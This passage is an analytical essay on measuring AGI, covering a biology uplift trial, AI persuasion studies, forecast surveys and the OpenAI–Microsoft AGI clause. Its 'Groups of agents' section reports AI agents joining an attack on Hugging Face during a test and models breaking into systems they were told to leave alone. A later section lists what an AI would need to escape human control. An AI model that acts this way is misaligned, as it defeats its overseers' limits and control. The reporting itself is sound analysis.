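Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this assumption in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, without being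 taught how, both groups attempted tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so in the group with language models (5.2%) and five in the group without (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit.

But the trial would have had trouble detecting an effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. If the models had doubled the odds of success, we would expect nine or ten people to succeed in the group using them instead of five, and a trial of this size would have detected such an effect only about 36% of the time.

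Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of those without the models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have somewhat reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it.

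The models' high scores didn't carry over for several reasons. A virologist can tell when a model's answer is wrong and ask a better question, while a beginner often can't. When participants had to choose pieces of DNA to join together, the models frequently gave them wrong sequences. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and participants both with and without language models named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out.

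Beginners seem to gain much more when they can do everything on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) compared beginners who had language models with beginners who had only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. It also reports that AI agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at tasks in automating laboratories. If automated laboratories become common, a lack of manual skill may no longer be much of an obstacle.

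Asking whether a model is AGI leaves out most of what determines the danger in biology. A model can't grow a virus by itself, so the risk also depends on the person using it, the equipment and the materials. The same model might help a beginner only a little but a trained biologist a great deal. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst AI could do.

Forecasters can say something useful about a specific result like this one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the trial found that language models made beginners five times as successful. They thought a human-caused outbreak would then be twice as likely. They evidently think other obstacles would remain, such as finding someone who wants to cause an outbreak.

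The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and testing newer ones in a laboratory takes a long time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial that tested whether Reflection's model helped beginners more than Kimi K3 did. The beginners only wrote plans, and the results weren't statistically significant. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

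### Persuading by volume

Persuasion differs from hacking and biology because the AI's advantage seems to come from speed more than skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments at AISI and the University of Oxford, with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

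The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
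| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | £30 an hour, eight hours of paid research, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, AI still led by 4.1 points.

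The AI lost its lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to roughly human length and speed. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without the limit, it sent 294 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims a persuader made predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when claims were false.

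A test of whether AI matches human persuaders could therefore give either answer. The AI tied with well-prepared experts when it was held to human speed and compared message for message, but it beat them easily without the speed limit, as in ordinary use. Most measures of AGI would miss this kind of advantage. The ten-ability score, for example, gives no extra credit for being far faster than a person. A political campaign could also run thousands of copies at once, which no test of a single conversation measures.

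In the fourth experiment, people had a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation with an AI is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for good, though nobody knows what a conversation every day would do. The participants were also paid to read messages from strangers, whereas most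 voters can stop reading.

### Measuring automated AI research

AI that does AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, even if it weren't good at persuasion, biology or running a shop. Even Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of it. But the people best able to measure this capability work at the companies with the most to gain from good results.

Anthropic publishes its own index of how far AI has taken over its research, but METR suspects that the index exaggerates progress. AISI calculates from METR's measurements that the 80% time horizon for software tasks has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or grown about sevenfold a year. AI is clearly getting better at writing software quickly, but OpenAI's research agents often fail and the tests that models designed for METR were useless, so there is much less reason to think that AI can decide what research to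 do.

An index of the share of research that AI does can also mislead even if all its figures are correct. Suppose, as in Narayanan's estimate for software engineering, that AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The project then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
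| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Going from 25% to 50% adds little speed, while going from 95% to 99% makes research five times as fast. An index that rose by the same amount each month would look like steady progress until very near the end. Real research wouldn't follow the formula exactly, because experiments take computing time no matter how quickly someone designs them. But the formula shows why people should look closely at the tasks that still need humans, not just at the average.

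AGI is a poor guide to when AI research will stop depending on people, because it requires abilities that the research may not need. A model could fail tests of hearing, tact and household work and still do the last 5% of a researcher's job. Another could pass nearly every test of general ability but be unable to choose a good experiment, so the research would still depend on people.

### Groups of agents

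Most evaluations score one system at a time, but companies increasingly use many agents together. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during what was supposed to be a test of their hacking ability. No one could have predicted that the agents would act together just from knowing how general any one of them was.

Later that month, agents also exceeded their instructions in one of AISI's own tests. OpenAI says that AISI had asked models to break into three connected practice networks but leave several named systems alone. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others another company's models. Anthropic has also published an account of incidents during its own hacking tests.

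These events depend partly on how a model behaves, which ability scores don't measure. If a test gives a point for reaching the goal, a model that reaches it by attacking a forbidden system may get the same point as one that obeys the rules. A more capable model can do more damage when it breaks the rules, but its capability doesn't determine whether it will break them.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think that general intelligence may first appear in groups of agents, which they call "patchwork AGI". No single agent would be an AGI, but each would have skills that others lacked, and together they could do whatever people routinely do.

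One paper gives the example of four agents producing a report on a company's finances that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent plans the work and asks the second to find news and official filings. The third extracts the figures from the filings, the fourth writes code to analyse them, and the first combines the results.

Companies have a financial reason to build such groups. Most tasks don't need the most capable model, so a firm can cut costs by having a coordinating program send each task to a cheaper specialist. AI agents may also work together more easily than people do. They can exchange information very quickly, and one coordinator can deal with every member directly, without layers of managers.

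A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that its abilities could accumulate gradually as agents learn to buy help from one another, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinating program. In the sudden case, each agent would be only as capable as before, so tests of individual agents would show no change. To detect it, someone would have to track which tasks groups can complete that no single member can, and how fast the range of those tasks is growing.

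One difficulty with the idea is that a group can make up for a member's weakness only if another member doesn't share it. If every language model is bad at learning from months of experience, adding more models won't help. People could do what the models can't, and Tomašev and colleagues allow this as long as the people do only narrow jobs and the AI sets the goals. They concede that human help could make the concept trivial, since a group that includes capable people can obviously do what people can.

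The paper is about large future networks of agents, not the ones companies have now. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't establish that a patchwork AGI is close either, because agents can coordinate on one kind of task without being generally capable as a group. But it is a practical reason to test groups of agents as well as individual ones.

### Harm from systems already in use

Some AI does harm without being impressive at anything. Suppose a city's cameras check 100,000 faces a day against a list of suspects and wrongly match one in 1,000. The police will get 100 false matches a day. If the system makes twice as many mistakes with one ethnic group, members of that group face twice the risk of being stopped for nothing. Yet this system is clearly not AGI, since it can't write a sentence or play chess.

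Making the system more capable wouldn't necessarily make it less harmful. If it made no false matches, the police would stop fewer innocent people, but the government could reliably follow everyone in the city. Whether that is acceptable depends on who controls the cameras and what the law allows.

Entry-level jobs can also disappear long before AI can do anyone's whole job. If a firm employs ten junior analysts and an AI can do the routine 60% of their work, four people could do the rest, so the firm might hire far fewer graduates. Years later it might run short of senior analysts, because people usually learn the difficult parts of the job by starting with the easy ones. A labour ministry waiting for AI to match a skilled adult would miss both changes.

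The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, argues that talk of AGI makes such harms harder to deal with. It thinks the prospect of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives, because the race to build AGI seems inevitable. It also argues that the promise of AGI is so large that it can appear to justify any harm. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about the energy AI uses by arguing that people weren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so AI was the better hope.

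AI Now's other complaint is about who counts as an expert. When people talk about AI as a coming machine that will transform everything, the engineers building it seem to be the natural authorities, and workers are treated as people the change happens to. But nurses have asked for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in their children's schools. They know things about wards and classrooms that engineers don't. A nurse might know, for example, that a monitoring system gives so many false alarms that staff have begun to ignore it.

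The second complaint is persuasive whatever one thinks about AGI. The first is harder to establish, since governments may leave AI alone for other reasons, such as corporate lobbying or a wish for economic growth. AI Now itself describes people with direct experience struggling to be heard throughout the past decade, so part of the problem must predate the current excitement about AGI.

Separating present harms from future catastrophes can also be a mistake. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways that current and near-term AI could increase the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse from already identified causes. If so, a government that prepared for AGI but ignored today's systems would neglect part of the long-term danger as well as present harms.

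### What a list of skills leaves out

Replacing a single threshold with separate tests for each ability can miss some of the largest risks, which come from combinations of abilities. To escape human control, for example, an AI would probably need to get access to computers, obtain money, deceive or persuade people, and carry out a long plan. A regulator with a separate limit for each of these abilities might approve a system that falls slightly below every limit but could do serious harm by using them all together.

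AISI's hacking tests are an example on a smaller scale. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises that test one skill at a time. AISI built its simulated networks because such exercises can't show whether a model can link dozens of steps into a complete attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and failing at any of them ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish 19% of its attacks. If it improves by four percentage points, to 99% per step, it will finish 72%, almost four times as many. Models can often retry a failed step, so the real numbers would differ, but small gains in each skill can still have a large combined effect.

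Replacing human labour broadly is also different from replacing it one occupation at a time. When tractors took over farm work, people found jobs in factories and offices, many of which hadn't existed before. A list of occupations that AI can do would show each loss, but not whether workers had other jobs to move into. If AI learned new work as quickly as people do, it could take the newly created jobs too, and displaced workers could no longer rely on moving into them. This is why one of Toner's milestones is AI that is as adaptable as humans, rather than AI that can do some number of jobs.

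The idea of AGI helps people keep these possibilities in mind because it covers all of a system's abilities together. A careful list can include them too, as Toner's and Cotra's milestones do, and AISI could test a system's ability to hack, persuade and plan in a single exercise. But whoever writes the list has to think of the combinations first, and specialists in one danger may not; a biologist, for example, is unlikely to ask whether AI could also run the power stations.

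### Whether AGI crowds out other concerns

Even if the idea of AGI helps people think about some risks, it could do harm by drawing attention away from others. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) made a similar complaint about predictions of disaster, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why we shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them.

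The complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms depends on several claims, including that such talk makes politicians focus on the future and that this focus would stop them from dealing with current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds both largely unsupported. Attention to immediate problems hasn't fallen, and has sometimes grown, while talk of existential risk has increased. This doesn't rule out the possibility that attention to current harms would have grown even more without that talk.

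An experiment is a better test, because it can compare people who have heard about existential risk with similar people who haven't. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published such experiments in *PNAS* in 2025. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after exposure to stories about existential risk from AI, their participants became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to split between them.

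But the experiments tested messages about existential risk, not the term "AGI", which might have a different effect. For example, a promise that AGI will cure diseases could make people more patient with today's faulty systems, and experiments on extinction warnings can't show whether it does. The experiments also measured public concern, whereas AI Now is mainly worried about what governments do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, regulators' attention or whose expertise counts. One person can easily worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose, and money a foundation spends on one problem can't go to the other. To test whether existential risk crowds out other concerns in such institutions, researchers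 would have to track their hearings and grants.

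## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Committees and foundations that want to prepare for AGI often begin by asking when it will arrive. Forecasters have given dates from 2028 to the end of the century, partly because they were forecasting different things. Such a date is useful to a planner only if the planner can compare it with other people's dates, check it against events and base a decision on it.

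### Two dates 69 years apart

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which reports a survey from October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of invited researchers took part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that people who see little risk in AI had been less likely to open the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but within each group, people who see little risk could still have been less likely to respond.

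In the survey, 1,714 respondents answered questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question, about the full automation of labour, went to 774 respondents. Full automation arrives when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions for both questions were to consider what would be feasible rather than what anyone would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

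Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves.

| Average forecast in 2023 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 |

The average curve reaches 50% in 2047. People often call that year the median forecast, but it is not the middle respondent's answer. Individual answers varied enormously. The 2023 average was more precise than the 2022 average only because more people took part, not because they agreed more.

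Respondents asked about tasks put even odds of HLMI 24 years away, while those asked about occupations put even odds of full automation 93 years away. This 69-year gap is very hard to justify. A machine that can do all of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply can do the surgeon's job, so HLMI should bring full automation with it. If anything, full automation should come slightly earlier, because a machine could do every existing job without being able to do every conceivable task. Grace and colleagues often gave different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents, so the group asked about tasks is unlikely to have simply contained more optimists.

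Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. If the two questions describe the same event, they think the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question changed people's answers. But they allow that respondents may not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected. The questions also had different lead-ins. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that might be among the last to be automated.

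Perhaps "task" made people think of something small, such as transcribing a recording, while "occupation" reminded them of everything else a worker must handle. That would help explain the answers, but it would also mean that many people who answered the HLMI question weren't forecasting HLMI. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a very high bar and includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones.

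### Later surveys and other wordings

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey, starting with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which surveyed 352 researchers. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the series, conducted the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for the latest round come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

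| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% | Full automation, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts still couldn't fully explain the gap. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled. The answers also predate what AI systems achieved in 2025 and 2026.

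Newspapers usually report the HLMI date alone. Grace (2022) acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that this figure was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. AI Impacts' reanalysis of the survey data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the two questions and gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is a better guide to what researchers think than the date from either question alone, but at 55 years it is too wide to help planners much. Some of that uncertainty comes from how the questions were worded rather than from doubts about AI itself.

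Even if forecasters agreed on a definition, the wording of the question would still affect their forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave all respondents the same definition of HLMI, but asked half for the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years and the other half for the number of years until the chance reached a given level. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

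A third method asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If that rate continued, the median area would reach human-level ability in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation, which makes the later date look like an outlier. But the calculation assumes that progress won't slow near the end, and people who gave late dates for full automation may have expected that it would.

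Researchers' forecasts changed less for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that processes payments. Between 2022 and 2023, the average forecast for 32 such tasks moved one year earlier, while the forecasts for HLMI and full automation moved 13 and 48 years earlier. Researchers expected most of the tasks within about a decade, so those dates had less room to move. Even so, researchers don't seem to have estimated HLMI dates by considering how long the remaining tasks would take.

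### Forecasts of different things

Other well-known forecasts differ in who made them as well as in what they forecast. Metaculus has two questions about AGI. "Weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a text-only Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The "first general AI system" requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, assemble a complicated model car, and answer exam questions and programming problems.

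The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a much more demanding definition: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project forecasts when its "automated coder" will arrive.

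| Forecast | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, using Kokotajlo's figures | AI matters more to coding than the human programmers do | About May 2028 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
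| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines could do every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, full automation | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 |

The first date is Kokotajlo's 21 months counted from August 2026. The Metaculus dates are from late July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's is from its June 2026 update.

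Differences between definitions explain part of this range. Coding is only one kind of work, and AI could automate coding decades before it could wire a house. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date than the AI researchers surveyed about HLMI, even though the experts' definition mostly leaves out physical work and they answered more than a year later, after AI had improved greatly. Both differences should have made their date earlier. The experts must either have disagreed with the AI researchers about how fast AI will progress or have understood the question differently.

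The 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. Someone who held both views would give only a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050, so their date for even odds overall would be after 2050.

Metaculus's earlier date, August 2028, is probably a poor guide to when AI will have the required mathematical ability, since models that can prove research theorems shouldn't have much trouble with a school exam. Forecasters may instead doubt that a system will pass the Turing test, or that anyone will bother to run all four tests on one system. The date forecast for an exact question can therefore depend on the details of its criteria, even when the question is easy to settle.

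Alexander avoids a common confusion by forecasting adoption separately from capability. He gives even odds that AI will actually do at least half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 25% chance that this takes less than three years. Someone who expects AGI in 2034 can therefore also expect offices to look fairly normal in 2040.

### Letting experts decide whether it has happened

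A forecaster can avoid writing an exact test by asking what experts will say later. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked its panel about possible states of AI in 2030. As a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* explains, the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would choose a "rapid" progress scenario as the closest match. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario, then corrected it after criticism.

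The correction matters because experts with very different forecasts can give the same answer. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case everyone on the panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Another is certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Both answer 23%, even though the second expert sees no chance of rapid progress.

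In its AGI question, the institute avoids this problem by asking whether most panellists will agree, which has a yes-or-no answer. A forecaster still has to guess how her colleagues will apply the definition, and researchers can apply even a shared definition very differently. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said it already exists, while 4% said nobody can ever build it. The poll was small and may not represent the field.

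### Why definitions matter more as AI gets closer

Cotra claims in Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition can double or triple a forecast when AI is only a few years away. Time horizons are a simple way to test this claim.

Suppose that the 50% horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months. The number of months until it reaches some target is then

4 × log₂(target ÷ 16).

Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, or about 28 months. The dates are later if AI has to succeed 80% of the time and that horizon starts at 3.1 hours.

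| "Powerful AI" means completing | Half the time | 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 14 months | 23 months |
| One working year | 28 months | 37 months |

Changing the definition from a month's work to a year's work doubles the forecast wait, and also requiring 80% reliability brings it to nearly three times the original. Two people who agree about every fact could still make forecasts almost two years apart because they use different definitions. If horizons doubled every seven months instead of every four, all the waits would be longer, but their ratios would stay the same.

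By the same formula, the choice of milestone matters proportionally more as AI gets closer to both. Going from a working month to a working year always takes about 14 months at this rate. When AI's horizon was one minute, the two milestones would have been about 53 and 67 months away, so choosing the harder one would have made the wait only about 25% longer. From a horizon of 100 hours, they would be 3 and 17 months away, so choosing the harder one would make the wait almost six times as long.

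This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because METR's figures are uncertain for tasks this long and nobody knows whether the doubling will continue. But forecasters do make similar calculations. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Starting from May 2026, the formula gives January 2028 for a three-month project at 50% success and October 2028 at 80%. Mid-2028 is between these dates, but the agreement adds little evidence if the extrapolations use similar trends.

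The choice of definition can also matter a great deal in long-range forecasts, if people expect the last tasks to be especially hard. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that within 50 years it could automate 99%. On these forecasts, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. Assuming that horizons double steadily would hide such a difficulty, because every doubling would then take the same amount of time.

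### Disagreement that definitions don't explain

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI. Three language models drafted most of their RAND report, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The report misdescribes the survey of AI authors in two places. It says full automation requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. It also says framing effects within one definition can shift dates by 10 to 15 years, but the difference for HLMI in 2023 was 17 years.

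The first mistake matters more. If respondents had been forecasting deployment, slow adoption could explain much of the 69-year gap, and there would be less reason to attribute the gap to the wording. Neither mistake undermines the broader conclusion, which the surveys support. Within each survey, groups asked about the same events gave different dates. Grace and colleagues found that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had taken it in North America. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people attending a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the other two conferences.

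Asking about something more specific than AGI doesn't remove the disagreement either. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about when it might happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more about what the newest systems can do, or they may have chosen their jobs because they already expected rapid progress, and interviews aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

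Sarma and colleagues group the remaining disagreements around whether current methods can produce AGI, how fast AI will spread, and how suddenly its abilities will grow. Forecasts can also change a lot while a definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025, forecasts for Metaculus's AGI questions had moved from about 50 years away to about five, even where the test includes robotics.

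### Checking forecasts and using them

Nobody will be able to check a date like 2047 for a long time, and if nothing has happened by 2048, that won't prove a forecaster who said "50% by 2047" wrong. Sarma and colleagues therefore list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

Forecasts of specific results over short periods are much easier to score. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, even though superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The heads of AI companies were mostly somewhat too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who took the company heads' six-month predictions and allowed six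 to 18 months for them would have done quite well.

Moving the panel's 2050 date somewhat earlier seems reasonable, since people who underestimated AI's progress for 18 months may still be underestimating it. But they could have been wrong about how quickly scores would rise and right that the last few occupations will take decades. This record comes from specific forecasts, and someone still has to show that it carries over to forecasts of AGI.

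Even a correct date might not be much use. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials have tended to ignore forecasts, partly because they can't see from a bare probability how their decisions would change the outcome. They suggest asking conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment plan or a diplomatic agreement. A minister deciding whether to fund chip factories could learn something from two forecasts, one with the factories and one without, even if both predicted dates were several years too late.

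A perfect forecast of when HLMI will arrive would also leave decades of uncertainty about its effects, if the survey's respondents are right. Grace and colleagues asked them for the chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster worldwide after HLMI, and the median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within 30.

### Whether splitting the question helps

Toner and Cotra would replace the question about AGI with several specific ones. This makes forecasts easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting a problem into parts gave better estimates than answering it directly when the answer was an extreme and very uncertain number. Otherwise, it often made estimates worse.

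Splitting an estimate into parts helps when the errors in the parts partly cancel out. Suppose a person's direct guess at a quantity is typically wrong by a factor of ten, but she can also calculate it by multiplying four other quantities, each of which she typically gets wrong by a factor of two. If those four errors are independent, her result will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. If they all go in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 16.

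AI timelines are uncertain enough that splitting the forecast into parts is worth trying, but the errors in those parts probably aren't independent. Someone who overestimates how quickly AI will learn to code will probably also overestimate how quickly it will learn to choose experiments, because the same beliefs about progress affect both guesses. MacGregor and Armstrong also studied quantities with known answers, so they could check the estimates. Nobody can yet do that for the date of an unprecedented event.

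Describing an event in more detail can also make it seem more likely. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a random death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their average answers added up to 73%. The separate items covered the same deaths, but listing them reminded people of possibilities they had overlooked or underrated.

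A list can also hide possibilities. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When several major branches were removed, the share of failures attributed to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but people put it at only 14%. A government with a careful list of AI milestones could likewise give too little thought to whatever the list leaves out.

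Unpacking AGI can raise or lower a forecast, depending on what the forecaster lists. If she lists several routes to AGI, such as better memory, automated research or cheaper computing, its arrival will tend to seem more likely. If she lists everything that has to go right, she will notice more ways for it to fail. Five independent steps with an 80% chance each have only a 33% chance of all succeeding. But success at the first step may make the others more likely. If each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the total is 65%.

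This may help explain the 69-year gap. Asking about surgeons, truck drivers and an occupation that might be among the last to be automated gives respondents concrete reasons why full automation could take a long time, while people who get the HLMI question have to think of such reasons themselves. Unpacking would push the dates in the direction Grace and colleagues observed, although nobody has shown that it accounts for 69 years. AI Impacts could test this by omitting the occupation questions for a random half of the people who get the full-automation question. It could also show some respondents both definitions together, and ask anyone who gives very different dates what machines would still be unable to do in the years between.

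## What thresholds do in contracts, safety policies and law

An unclear definition of AGI does limited harm in a survey but can do more in a contract. For several years, valuable rights in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived. Companies and governments have also acted on narrower thresholds, such as the ability to break into well-defended computers or the amount of computation used in training.

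### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would raise money by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI built AGI. This suited OpenAI's stated mission, because investors could profit from the early products without owning the technology that was supposed to benefit everyone. But the companies needed a way to tell when OpenAI had built AGI, and the phrase in OpenAI's charter about outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" didn't give them one.

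In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. They would count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The report relied on documents OpenAI had given investors, and the figure doesn't appear in the companies' later announcements about their partnership.

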